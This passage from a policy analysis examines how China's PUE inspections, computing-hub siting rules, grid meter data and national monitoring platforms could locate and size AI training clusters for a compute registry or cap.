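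On the form, the company also reports its meters at three locations: the low-voltage side of the transformers, the circuits from the backup generators, and the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery system that keeps servers running through a power cut. The transformer and generator meters record the power entering the site. The UPS meter is closest to the servers, so it is the best guide to how much power the servers use.

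Companies may follow any of three measurement standards as long as they state which one, so two identical sites could report slightly different PUEs. GB 40879 measures the site's total electricity before it enters the transformer, which includes the transformer losses that meters on the low-voltage side miss.

For each month, the company enters the electricity used by the whole site and by the computing equipment. The official PUE is the site's yearly total divided by the equipment's. For the 10 MW site at 1.2, that is 105.1 million kWh divided by 87.6 million kWh.

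A local inspection agency then checks the forms for completeness, consistency and calculation errors, and sends back any that fall short. Its inspectors next visit the site to examine the meters' calibration certificates, the original readings, the monthly energy reports and the supporting bills, and to recalculate the PUE. They copy or photograph the important records and may question staff. The company's manager, the head of the team and the inspectors sign the result. If the site is using energy unreasonably, officials send the company a letter with recommendations.

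After the inspections, the province sends MIIT summary tables with a row for each data center, listing its owner, address, purpose, server types, number of devices, standard racks, yearly electricity and PUE. The tables have no column for the computing equipment's electricity, but an official in Beijing can calculate it by dividing the yearly total by the PUE. The tables are the closest thing to a compute registry in the inspection system. An official could make a first list of candidate clusters by sorting the rows by computing load and keeping those that mention GPU servers or AI training.

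How complete that list would be depends on how many sites the inspectors reach. In 2026, MIIT told provinces to inspect, in principle, every company in a group of industries over 2026 and 2027, according to 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper. The group includes computing facilities, steel and cement. Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* dates the plan to 11 May and relays an analysis that the plan made AI's energy use a national strategic concern. The inspections were not new, since MIIT had written the manual two years earlier. The more important change for a registry is the aim of inspecting every company in the group.

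### Shanghai's lists

Shanghai publishes the names of the sites it checks. The city's economy and information technology commission issued the 2026 list (上海市经济信息化委, 2026), which follows a similar notice from August 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites on the priority inspection list | 10 | 17 |
| Other sites with more than 800 standard racks | 77 | 94 |
| Deadline for priority sites | 15 September | 11 September |
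| Deadline for the others | 30 September | 11 September |

Sites on the priority list follow MIIT's manual. The others report through the city's online platform for monitoring energy use and carbon emissions, and show whether they met the efficiency standards. Both groups must also deliver two stamped paper copies to the city's energy conservation center. After the center reviews the reports, the commission decides which sites to visit.

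Eight hundred standard racks amount to 2 MW of equipment, enough for about 1,600 H100s. The owner of a 10,000-H100 cluster would have to spread it over at least seven facilities to keep each one below that threshold.

Several names on the lists point to AI. Tencent has an AI computing center in the city, with buildings D5 and D6 on the priority list in 2025 and D7 and D8 in 2026. SenseTime, an AI company, has two buildings on the longer 2026 list, and GDS, which rents out data center space, has one called its "artificial intelligence project". But most entries are telephone company buildings, cloud sites or numbered data centers whose names don't indicate what they are used for. The city collects data on power, rack numbers and purpose but leaves it out of the public lists.

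The lists are also hard to compare across years. The total rose from 87 to 111, partly because the city changed how it counts. In 2025, China Telecom's information park and SenseTime's computing center had one entry each. In 2026, the park had five and SenseTime two, one for each building. Listing by building gives a registry more precise locations but can split one training cluster into several rows.

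Site names can also change. A company called Shanghai Shuyao had a site listed as GDS Shanghai No. 8 in 2025 and one listed as the Hengxu data center in 2026, presumably the same building. Five of the 17 priority sites in 2026 carry the GDS name but belong to four registered companies. A registry would need a permanent number for each building and a record of who controls each company. Without them, officials could count a renamed site twice or miss that one firm runs several neighboring halls.

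None of the ten priority sites from 2025 is on the 2026 priority list, so Shanghai seems to be rotating them. At 17 a year, though, full inspections would take more than six years to cover all 111 sites. The city can meet MIIT's two-year goal only if the online reports count as inspections or if it makes far more visits in 2027.

The reports are also old by the time officials read them. Those due in September 2026 cover 2025, so a reading from January 2025 could be 20 months old. In the first three months of 2026, the number of standard racks in use nationwide rose from 13.73 million to 14.45 million, according to 中国电子报. The delay is a bigger problem for the cap test than for the location test.

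### Why PUE does not limit size

The inspection measures the electricity that goes to computing equipment, which officials would need to know to enforce a cap. But the limit they enforce is a ratio, so a 10 MW cluster and a 500 MW cluster both pass at 1.2, and an owner can double the servers and the cooling together and stay within the rules.

The ratio can even discourage an owner from using less power. If the owner of the site with 10 MW of computing equipment and 2 MW of everything else switches off a fifth of the servers, and the other 2 MW stays the same, the PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.25. A site in a hub would then exceed its limit because it was computing less. In practice, some of the cooling load would fall too, so the PUE would rise by less.

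PUE does make it harder for a company to hide part of a cluster by underreporting its computing equipment. If a company has 10 MW of equipment but reports 8 MW, and the grid company's bills show 12 MW for the whole site, the reported PUE is 1.5 rather than 1.2, which draws the inspectors' attention. To avoid this, the company would also have to falsify the site's total, which the grid company records separately.

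### False reports

A company that only wants to look efficient would instead overstate the power its computing equipment uses. If its site draws 13 MW and the servers use 10 MW, the true PUE is 1.3. To claim 1.2, it could report 10.8 MW of computing equipment, perhaps by counting some pumps or lighting as servers. A registry that relied on the report would overestimate the cluster's size by 8%. This error is fairly harmless for a cap, because the site would seem closer to the limit than it was.

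Such claims can earn a company money, because the city of Beijing pays up to 1,200 yuan for each tonne of coal equivalent (tce) that an efficiency project saves. Lowering power usage effectiveness from 1.5 to 1.2 with 10 MW of computing equipment saves about 3,200 tce a year, counting electricity by its heat content, which is worth up to 3.9 million yuan. The city pays only for savings that officials have verified, so a company would need to get false readings past them.

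There is no confirmed figure for how often data centers misreport their PUE. The 2024 action plan requires officials to punish companies that fake energy savings, so the government evidently thinks some do, but the plan names no offender. Shanghai's notices forbid companies to conceal, forge or alter data. MIIT's 2026 instructions require provinces to publish the names of companies that break the rules and to recheck those that inspectors caught in 2025. The instructions apply to all the industries in the program, so the published names could include steelworks as well as data centers.

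Site visits follow from the paper review, so false reports are most likely to escape detection when their figures are consistent. An inspector who suspects a false report can compare the site's total electricity use with the grid company's bills, but the figure for the computing equipment comes from meters inside the building. Under the manual, inspectors check those meters' certificates and original readings but are not required to install their own meters.

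## How sites are steered to the national computing hubs

The Chinese government also tries to influence where companies build data centers. A 2021 plan for computing hubs, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, called for coordinated policy on land, energy, water and electricity, partly to keep local governments from all rushing to build at once. The East Data West Computing program followed in 2022. If the program concentrated most training clusters in a few places, inspectors would have far fewer places to check.

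The program sorts computing work by how quickly users need the results. Eastern sites take urgent jobs such as autonomous driving, and western sites take work that can wait, including storage and model training. Companies have their own reasons to follow this pattern. Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data center operations, said in The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* that cloud services had to be close to their customers. AI training tolerates short delays but needs much more power per cabinet.

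### Eight hubs and ten data center clusters

Each hub contains one or two data center clusters, the smaller areas where officials most want large sites. A data center cluster is a group of buildings and may hold several training clusters or none. CCTV News' *算力网加速织就 八大枢纽各展所长* (2026) describes nine of the ten data center clusters. The tenth is the Yangtze delta's demonstration zone for green development, where Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang meet.

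| Hub | Data center clusters | Main use or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Within 2 milliseconds of Beijing, one way |
| Yangtze River Delta | Wuhu; green development demonstration zone | Wuhu sells several kinds of computing to the delta's industries |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area | Shaoguan | Processes data from Hong Kong and Macao and returns it |
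| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Chongqing sends some training work to Xinjiang |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Wind and solar power |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Hydropower and naturally cool caves |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Trains large models, mainly on Chinese chips |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Dry, cool desert air |

Fourteen of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, lie wholly or partly inside a national computing hub. Knowing that a training cluster is in a hub therefore narrows down its location much less than knowing which data center cluster it is in.

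### What the rules require

Most of the siting rules come from the 2024 action plan for greener data centers, which also set the PUE limit of 1.2 for projects in the hubs. Few of these rules directly bind companies.

| Instrument | What it asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for large sites | New large and very large data centers should go first to the hubs' data center clusters | Encourages |
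| 60% target | Hub regions take over 60% of the country's new computing by the end of 2025 | A goal for officials |
| 80% green power | New data centers in the hubs get over 80% of their electricity from renewable sources | Can bind through the energy review |
| Half-full rule | No new large sites in cities whose existing data centers are under half full | Binds "in principle" |
| Cheaper power and land | Lower costs in the west; deals between eastern and western regions | Encourages |
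| Faster approval | Quicker energy reviews for AI centers in the national AI plan | Directs officials; a benefit for companies |

The action plan calls the siting policy a "rigid constraint", but it sets no penalty for building a large site elsewhere. A site counts as large if it has at least 3,000 standard racks, so the policy covers a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which needs about 5,000 racks, but not one with just under 6,000 H100s.

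The 60% target applies to the hubs' share of all new computing in the country, so no single project can violate it. A company building in Hunan, outside the hubs, could not tell whether its site had pushed that share below 60%. It is unconfirmed whether the hubs reached the target by the end of 2025.

The green-power requirement has more force because the plan makes a project's renewable energy target an important part of its energy review. Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, notes that the policy's wording has changed from "strive for" 80% green power to "ensure" it. But companies can comply by buying green certificates, so a data center doesn't need a wind farm nearby. The requirement also applies only to the hubs, so it adds a burden to sites there. It steers companies west mainly because wind and solar power are cheap and plentiful in several western hubs.

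Even requirements written as binding can take years to have an effect. Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for its part of the Chengdu-Chongqing hub, gives a PUE of 1.3 for new data centers in 2025 and sets the national limit of 1.2 as a target only for 2027. The same table leaves the 2025 green-power share of new sites blank.

### The half-full rule

The half-full rule is the closest the action plan comes to a ban. Officials should in principle not plan new data center clusters or large projects in a city where data centers have been running for more than a year and fewer than half of the city's racks are in use. The phrase "in principle" (*yuanze shang*) leaves room for exceptions.

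A glossary from Beijing's city government defines occupancy as racks in use divided by total racks. Suppose a city has 10,000 standard racks, of which 4,500 are in use. Its occupancy is 45%, so it should not plan another large site. It could reach 50% by filling 500 more racks. Retiring 1,000 empty racks would also bring it to 50%, without changing the amount of computing. The ratio also doesn't measure how busy the servers are. A city with no data centers appears free to build.

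To apply the rule, officials need a count of racks in every city with a data center, including cities far from any hub. That count would be more useful to a registry than the rule itself, although it does not separate AI servers from ordinary ones.

### Prices and approvals

Cheaper electricity probably draws more sites west than any of these rules. According to a China Mobile manager quoted in Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*, the full cost of electricity for computing centers is about 0.33 yuan per kWh in Inner Mongolia, compared with 0.76 to 0.80 yuan around Beijing and in the Yangtze delta. At those prices, a data center with an average load of 20 MW would save 75 to 82 million yuan a year in Inner Mongolia.

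Goldman Sachs estimates that building in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, also costs about 20% less than in China's biggest cities, according to Olcott and Wu (2026) in *الصين تسابق الزمن لبناء المزيد من مراكز البيانات*, an Arabic edition of a Financial Times article. The action plan adds to the west's appeal by encouraging eastern and western regions to pair up and trade data for land. Under the plan, officials are also to abolish local governments' electricity discounts for energy-intensive industries, which limits how far a city can undercut its neighbors.

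Provinces are supposed to speed up energy reviews and guarantee power for AI computing centers in the national plan for major AI facilities. Officials must have some list of these projects to do that, and a company has good reason to want its project on it.

The research firm BloombergNEF says large projects now need national approval before construction can start, according to Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín*. That would let Beijing decide where a large site is built instead of merely encouraging a location. Which rule BloombergNEF means is unconfirmed. It could be the energy review's national tier, if that tier covers data centers.

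### Where the computing went

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the hubs to host over 70% of China's computing through 2060, according to China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026). This forecast is the only available estimate of the hubs' share of capacity, and an official figure for their current share is unconfirmed.

China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaflops, or about 2.59 million petaflops, at the end of September 2026, according to World Journal's *算力互聯網大會武漢開幕* (2026). The table compares local figures for three places in the north and northwest with that total.

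| Place | Computing in petaflops | Date | Compared with national AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia, whole region | 363,000 | August 2026 | 14% |
| Qingyang, Gansu | 306,000 | October 2026 | 12% |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | 283,100 | August 2026 | 11% |

The figure for Inner Mongolia comes from Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026), and the one for Qingyang from CCTV News' *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). The three places' combined capacity equals about 37% of national AI computing. Their true share is probably a little lower, because some of that capacity is ordinary computing; in May, AI accounted for 94% of Inner Mongolia's total. Local governments may also measure capacity at a different numerical precision from the national agencies.

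A registry based on racks would miss most of this concentration. Qingyang has just over 110,000 standard racks in service, about 0.7% of the 15.56 million in use nationally in June, but roughly 12% of the country's AI computing. Its reported capacity works out to 2.8 petaflops per rack, compared with about 2 petaflops per standard rack for H100 servers. Qingyang's mostly Chinese chips are unlikely to deliver more computing per watt than an H100, so either its racks exceed the 2.5 kW standard or its computing figure uses a looser measure.

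Electricity use has grown quickly in the hubs, which 王 describes as the main source of growth in computing's power demand. The average growth rates, compounded over three years, imply the following:

| Hub | Average growth per year | Multiple after three years |
|---|---|---|
| All eight hubs | 39.5% | 2.7 |
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | 33.3% | 2.4 |
| Inner Mongolia | 66.5% | 4.6 |

The hubs' share of computing centers' 2025 electricity use is unconfirmed. In Gui'an, Guizhou's data center cluster, electricity use by "big data" customers kept growing in 2026, rising 52.2% to 1.93 billion kWh in the first half of the year, according to ChinaTechNews' *AI and Data Centers Surge in Guian* (2026). That is an average load of about 444 MW across an area with 27 large and very large data centers.

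The east still has much of the older capacity. In 2025, the International Energy Agency said most Chinese data centers were there, as Ye reported. BloombergNEF now counts more than half of the country's data center projects in the north and northwest but expects those regions to have only about a third of operating capacity in 2030. Geographic concentration therefore helps more with finding new sites than existing ones.

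### Zhongwei, Horinger and Ulanqab

Zhongwei, on the edge of the Tengger Desert, has 10 large data center parks. Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Meituan and ByteDance run data operations there, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). The city's data administration says the sites support the training and running of 13 large AI models. Since its officials can count the models, they presumably know which companies are training them, but the energy review doesn't collect that information.

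In May, a 500 MW solar farm began directly supplying part of a China Mobile data center, and a 1,500 MW wind farm was due to follow in September. The farms' operator expects them to cover the 2.29 billion kWh a year that Zhongwei's existing and planned data centers need. That is an average load of 261 MW, about an eighth of the farms' combined capacity, so an analyst who estimated the data centers' size from the capacity of the wind and solar farms next to them would greatly overestimate it.

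Horinger is a district of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. China Information News reported in June that the city has more than 125,000 petaflops of computing, 96% of it for AI. A dedicated line supplies its data center cluster from a 360 MW wind and solar project that can deliver over 700 million kWh a year, an average of about 80 MW. The head of one AI center there said in Xinhua's *Prairie wind propels green computing power development in north China* that electricity cost about two-thirds less than at projects in Beijing.

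Banks also build data centers in Horinger. Xinhua's *N China's Hohhot drives green computing power with data center construction* (2026) shows one under construction for Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. An inspector with a list of Horinger's buildings would still have to work out which ones hold training clusters.

Hohhot has only about two-fifths of Inner Mongolia's computing. The biggest building boom is in Ulanqab, a separate city about 350 km from Beijing. Companies are building or planning 89 data centers there, according to Olcott and Wu. An unnamed executive told them the companies had committed to about 15 GW of capacity. By comparison, all of China's computing centers had an average load of 19.4 GW in 2025. Even if much of the 15 GW is never built, Ulanqab could soon hold a large part of the country's AI computing. DeepSeek and Z.AI, two leading Chinese AI developers, are among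 the companies planning sites of a gigawatt or more in the area.

It is unconfirmed whether all of Ulanqab's parks belong to the official Horinger cluster. An inspector working from only the ten cluster names might look in the wrong city. Some sites are also harder to spot than a new campus. ZData, for example, bought a closed high school in Ulanqab and is turning it into a data center.

### Building outside the hubs

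Xinjiang, in the far northwest, is not in any of the hubs, but Chongqing has been sending training work there. The data travels about 2,000 km to data centers that run on Xinjiang's wind and solar power, and the finished models return for use in Chongqing's industries. The city's 2026 plan also supports companies in building clusters of 10,000 or more chips at a jointly developed base in Xinjiang.

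Chongqing wants to increase the AI computing it can assign to users from 30,000 petaflops in 2025 to 100,000 in 2027. The plan doesn't say how much of this will be in Xinjiang. If Chongqing reported the whole amount as its own, national statistics would place any chips in Xinjiang in a hub 2,000 km away. The energy reviews for those chips would still be in Xinjiang's files, because reviews are filed where the data center is built. A registry should therefore record a cluster's physical address separately from the city that uses it.

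Companies seem likely to build more data centers outside the hubs. Wood Mackenzie expects local grid limits to push some new sites into other areas rich in renewable energy. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) cites reports that companies will build more in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two western regions outside the hubs. Both have more wind and solar power than the grid can use.

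Some central provinces are also investing. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, offers computing subsidies, electricity rebates and a 2 billion yuan fund that has paid out 1.085 billion, according to China Information News. It supports an AI computing center near Poyang Lake and calls itself a core node of the province's computing network. Neighboring Hubei won approval in August 2026 as the only regional node in central China for a national system that connects computing centers and is separate from the hubs. Official titles can therefore be misleading, because a "national node" may be in a province without a hub.

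### Idle centers and local competition

CAICT's 2025 report suggested that some of the AI centers that local governments paid for get little use. Dagong Credit describes temporary shortages of computing alongside capacity that has sat idle for long periods. The action plan aimed for national rack occupancy of at least 60% by the end of 2025, which allows up to 40% of racks to be empty. The number of AI centers that were idle in 2025 is unconfirmed.

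Idle centers matter for both of a registry's tests. A half-empty site with a large power connection could start training on short notice if a developer rented it or moved chips in. Until then, its electricity bill would show no sign of training. A registry should list such a site based on its connection and equipment, even if it has used little power for a year.

Local governments compete for projects, which helps explain how such sites came about. Hohhot sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million in vouchers that customers can spend on computing, and has set up a 3 billion yuan industry fund. Chongqing and Hubei also offer vouchers. BloombergNEF warns that enthusiasm for the government's push could create overcapacity like that in other Chinese industries.

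For now, this competition makes local governments eager to publicize their computing capacity. Zhongwei, for example, ranked fifth of 302 cities on a computing index in 2025. Cities may overstate their capacity to attract customers and central support, so their figures are more useful for finding sites than for judging their size. Under a cap, the incentive would reverse, and a city that had spent heavily on a training cluster might prefer to describe it as ordinary cloud computing.

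### The 2026 plans for computing and energy

In 2026, the government began to give more weight to power sources when deciding where to put data centers. In June, the NDRC described a layout of eight hubs, ten data center clusters and three regions for developing computing and electricity together, according to China.com.cn's *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026). The names of the three regions are unconfirmed, as is whether they all lie inside the hubs. The NDRC also said that market forces would play the decisive role in construction, which makes a strict regional quota less likely.

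The five-year energy plan published later that month replaces the term "data centers" with "computing power". Ma argues that the plan now treats computing as an electricity load for officials to plan and connect to clean energy. In July, the five-year renewable energy plan went further by requiring companies and officials to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). This requirement sounds more binding than the earlier instruction to favor the hubs, but its effect will depend on how provinces apply it.

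The main tool is green power direct connection, a dedicated line from a wind or solar plant to a user. By the end of September, 24 provinces had issued rules for such lines, and local governments had approved 12 projects for computing, according to People's Daily's *全国已批复算力设施绿电直连项目12个* (2026). Only 14 provinces lie in the hubs, so at least ten of the 24 are outside them. The new rules could spread data centers across more of the country, although the older rules favor the hubs.

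A data center with a dedicated power plant has a second set of permits, for the plant and the power line. These could help a registry because officials can compare them with the data center's energy review. But only 12 such projects have been approved, so these permits cover a small minority of sites.

In August, the NDRC also discussed a coordination mechanism for the largest projects. It brings together two grid companies, three telecommunications operators and several computing companies, according to Yicai's *国家发改委召开“六张网”重大项目协调调度机制会* (2026). It is meant to speed up construction, but its members could also tell the NDRC about large sites well before they open. However, it leaves out Mengxi, the separate grid company that supplies western Inner Mongolia, where Ulanqab is.

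### How much shorter the list becomes

A small team of inspectors would find the most AI computing by starting in the north and northwest. Inner Mongolia, Qingyang and Zhongwei have a little over a third of the country's AI computing, much of it in recently built parks. Including Ulanqab's planned sites would give officials early notice of many of the largest clusters expected over the next few years.

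The eastern hubs are harder to search. Shanghai alone has 111 data centers on its 2026 inspection lists. All of them are in a hub, but most are probably outside the Yangtze delta's two designated data center clusters, so an inspector who checked only the ten clusters would miss them.

The government has not published the locations of the 42 clusters with 10,000 or more chips that it counted at the end of 2025, so the share outside the hubs is unconfirmed. If they were spread as Wood Mackenzie forecasts for computing in general, up to 30% of them, or about 12, would be outside. The real number could be lower, because the biggest clusters have been moving to Inner Mongolia and other western hubs, or higher, if many provinces outside the hubs have built their own clusters of this size. The count is also out of date, because national AI computing grew by 63% in the first nine months of 2026.

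Officials enforcing a cap could not ignore even a dozen clusters. If they concentrated their checks on the hubs, a company trying to avoid inspection would have a reason to build elsewhere. Officials can use the hubs to decide which sites to visit first, but they would still need energy reviews and grid records from every province to find the rest.

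## What electricity meters and monitoring platforms record

An energy approval records how much energy a company expects its data center to use. Once the site is running, a grid company measures how much electricity it actually uses, and government platforms collect figures on its servers. Some of these platforms also count individual chips, which the energy reviews do not.

### The grid connection

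Before a data center can draw power, its owner must apply to the local grid company for a connection of a certain capacity and voltage. The grid company also assigns the site a customer category. The exact application form is unconfirmed and probably differs between grid companies.

Grid companies usually state capacity in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), the rating of the transformers. In a data center, 20,000 kVA can supply roughly 19 MW. The rating often overstates the load, because many data centers install two sets of transformers so that either can carry the whole site if the other fails. A site that never draws more than 12 MW could have 25,000 kVA of transformers, so an official who treated the rating as the load would overestimate it by about a factor of two. MIIT's inspection forms also record the number and size of the transformers, so an official could compare them with the grid company's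 figure.

Supply voltage is a rough guide to a data center's size. Chinese grid companies typically supply loads of up to about 10 MW at 10 kilovolts and much larger ones at 110 or 220 kilovolts. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs nearly 17 MW including cooling, so it would need either several 10-kilovolt lines or a higher-voltage connection.

The customer category is less useful because electricity tariffs put data centers in the same broad business class as factories and shops. A finer label, like the one behind Shenzhen's data center totals, requires someone to have recognized the site as a data center. An AI company that fills two floors of its own office building with servers might appear in the records as a software firm.

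### Meter readings and who holds them

Large business customers in China generally pay for the electricity they use and, separately, for either their transformer capacity or their highest demand in the month. Customers who pay by demand have a measured peak on every bill. A peak is better suited to a cap than a yearly total is, because a company could run a cluster at 40 MW for six months, switch it off for the other six and report an average load of 20 MW.

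Smart meters for customers of this size commonly store a reading every 15 minutes. How often each grid company collects those readings from data centers is unconfirmed. The grid company in Shenzhen must collect them more than once a month, because the published total for 1 to 27 May could not have come from ordinary monthly bills. A grid company that collects readings daily could notice the next day that a site's load had doubled, probably well before the change appeared in an energy review database.

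Three companies hold the meter data for the national computing hubs:

| Grid company | Hubs it supplies |
|---|---|
| State Grid | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, Yangtze River Delta, Chengdu-Chongqing, Gansu, Ningxia |
| China Southern Power Grid | Guangdong (in the Greater Bay Area hub), Guizhou |
| Inner Mongolia Power Group | Western Inner Mongolia, including Horinger and Ulanqab |

The central government owns the first two. Inner Mongolia Power belongs to the regional government and supplies the west of the region, including Ulanqab, while State Grid supplies only the east. Officials in Beijing would therefore have to get readings for the planned gigawatt campuses in Ulanqab from a company that answers to the regional government.

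Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang visited Inner Mongolia Power in May 2026, according to etnet's *丁薛祥調研算力網建設* (2026). On the same trip, he visited a regional platform that monitors and schedules computing, and called for stronger monitoring. Whether the grid company and the platform exchange data is unconfirmed.

A grid company also meters electricity only at the customer's boundary. If a landlord has one connection and rents halls to three AI developers, the grid company records one customer. The landlord probably meters each hall to bill the tenants, but it holds those readings privately.

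### Online monitoring of large energy users

The government has a separate system for large energy users of all kinds. China's Energy Conservation Law has long defined a key energy user as one that consumes at least 10,000 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year, and it lets officials add users that consume 5,000 to 10,000 tce. For a company that runs on electricity alone, these thresholds equal average loads of 9.3 and 4.6 MW if electricity is converted to tce by its heat content, and less than half that if it is converted by the coal burned to generate it.

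The Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission's list of key energy users for 2024 uses the same two bands. The entries for Dongcheng, a central district, include the Beijing companies of China Telecom and China Mobile, the cloud provider Tianyi Cloud and the data center operator Sinnet. They also include McDonald's and KFC, both above 10,000 tce. No single restaurant uses that much, so each entry must be a total for all of a company's outlets, and the district is presumably where the company has its registered office. An official could use the list to identify data center companies that use a lot of energy, but not to locate their buildings. The top band has no upper limit, so a company that uses 11,000 tce appears in the same band as one that uses a million.

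Companies in the system are supposed to submit their energy data online. In a notice on its work for the year, 上海市市场监督管理局 (2022), Shanghai's market regulator, told district officials to report key energy users that failed to collect and upload their data. The district's energy conservation department could then order the company to correct the problem or penalize it. The regulator also planned to review how data centers measure their energy use. Shaanxi also has such a system and issued a trial guide to data collection, *陕西省重点用能单位能耗在线监测系统技术规范 第1部分 数据采集指南* (2020).

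Shanghai also subsidizes online monitoring, and the market regulator's rules list data centers among the eligible projects. To qualify, a company must connect all of its first-level meters, which measure energy entering the site; at least 95% of its second-level meters, which usually cover a building or department; and at least 80% of its third-level meters, which cover large equipment. In a data center, the second- and third-level meters could measure the server halls separately from the cooling plant, which would give officials the computing load they need to apply a cap.

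A second subsidy, under Shanghai's *上海市用能单位能源管理中心验收办法*, goes to companies that build a central energy management system. To qualify, a data center must use at least 2,000 tce a year (an average load of about 1.9 MW, enough for some 1,100 H100s). The system must collect readings in real time, have run stably for at least six months, and be linked to the city's online platform for monitoring data centers' energy use.

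These are conditions for getting a subsidy, so a company that doesn't want the money can ignore them. The number of data centers that have linked their meters is unconfirmed, as is how often the companies' systems send readings to the city.

### Direct lines and on-site generation

A data center with its own wind or solar supply can use much more electricity than its grid bill shows. Suppose one uses 150 million kWh a year and gets 100 million of that over a dedicated line from a wind farm. Its grid bill shows only 50 million kWh, an average load of 5.7 MW instead of 17.1 MW. An official who relied on the bill would conclude that the site could power about 3,400 H100s, when it could power about 10,000.

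To calculate what the site really uses, an official needs several readings:

Site's use = power delivered by the plant + power bought from the grid − power sold to the grid − net charging of batteries

If the site has rooftop solar panels or runs its backup generators, their output must be added to the sum. A meter where power enters the data center, after all of these sources, would measure the total directly. It is unconfirmed which meters the current rules on direct connections require and who reads them.

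The problem is small so far because few data centers have a direct connection, but it is likely to grow. *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (The News, 2026) reports that the national energy plan for 2026 to 2030 encourages direct lines to data centers and, for industrial parks, lines that serve several users. On a shared line, the wind farm's output would not show how much power went to a data center rather than the factory next door, so a registry would need a reading for each user.

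### The national monitoring platform

Electricity records can't show what equipment a site has. The government has also been building platforms that monitor computing directly. These exist mainly to help customers find spare capacity, so their operators need to know what kind of chips each site has and how busy they are.

The National Data Administration's platform is a test system for monitoring and scheduling the national computing network. Its monitoring room is at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. The platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities and can schedule 110,000 petaflops, according to a Global Times article on the agency's annual report. That capacity is about 7% of China's 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025.

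Scheduling lets the platform send a customer's job to a site. Monitoring requires only that the platform receive the site's figures, and it covers far more computing than scheduling does. By June 2026, the platform monitored 1.37 million petaflops, about 72% of national AI computing, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026). It covered all ten data center clusters in the hubs and some places outside them. Deng Qing, who works on the computing network at the laboratory, told Wang and Wu that the platform gives real-time data on where computing is, its workload and how much of it is in use.

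If the facility count and the June total cover the same sites, the average site has about 1,200 petaflops, roughly as much as 1,200 H100s. The platform therefore appears to include sites well below the 10,000-chip threshold.

The platform's coverage has not kept up with construction. The monitored total on 28 August was 1.45 million petaflops, up only 6%, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). National AI computing had already reached 2.185 million petaflops in June and rose to 2.592 million by the end of September. The monitored share in late August was therefore between 56% and 66%, assuming that the agencies count computing the same way. Even at 66%, the platform missed about 735,000 petaflops, on paper equivalent to 73 clusters of 10,000 H100s. Some of the missing sites are probably new and may join once they have been running for a while.

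More than 20 companies and organizations that schedule computing joined the platform in August. They may bring in more sites, but their purpose is to sell capacity. It is unconfirmed whether any rule requires data centers to report to the platform. It is also unconfirmed whether the platform's figures come automatically from the servers or from forms that operators fill in. Wang and Wu report that a national committee on data standards has issued nine technical documents for the network, partly so that computing built on different chips can work under one system.

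Wang and Wu also report that the hubs had more than 80% of China's AI computing at the end of March 2026. Wood Mackenzie's forecast for computing in general was over 70%. If the 42 clusters with 10,000 or more chips are spread in the same way as AI computing, about eight are outside the hubs, rather than the 12 implied by Wood Mackenzie's forecast.

### MIIT's platform

MIIT has its own system, the China Computing Platform. Ten provinces had linked their local platforms to it by August 2025, according to Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*. A little over a year later, the chief engineer of CAICT said that the platforms of all 31 provinces were connected and that officials could now establish how much computing the country has and monitor it in operation, as reported in Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). Two weeks later, China Daily's *China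 bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) described the platform as "steadily connecting" the 31, so some of the links may be incomplete.

Xinhua listed the problems that the platform was meant to solve, including unclear totals and delayed monitoring. Officials had been approving the energy use of large data centers in the years before the announcement, so the approval files alone had evidently not given them a reliable count.

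The platform has gathered billions of monitoring records, but what each record contains and how often sites send one are unconfirmed. Its marketplace has over 200 service providers, more than 2,000 computing products and over 10,000 registered business users.

In September the State Council, China's cabinet, called for stronger monitoring and scheduling of computing and closer planning of computing and electricity, according to Xinhua's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the two national platforms will merge as a result. In January, CAICT's *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* (2026) still described the country's computing platforms as separate networks, some by industry and others by region.

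### Computing resource identifiers

MIIT is also giving computing resources standard identifiers, which could serve as entry numbers in a registry. Under its plan for connecting computing resources (*算力互联互通行动计划*), each resource would get a code based on its owner, industry, location, type and specification. The codes would cover AI computing, ordinary computing and supercomputers. The ministry sent the plan to provincial regulators and the big telecommunications companies in a notice dated 29 May 2025. It aimed to have the standards, identifiers and rules largely in place by 2026 and most of the country's "public computing" connected by 2028.

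A second document, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, describes how a supplier gets an identifier. The system has one national node, plus regional and industry nodes that report to it. By June 2026, the government had approved 17 regional nodes.

1. The supplier registers with a node's service center, which verifies it.
2. The node's identifier system assigns a unique code.
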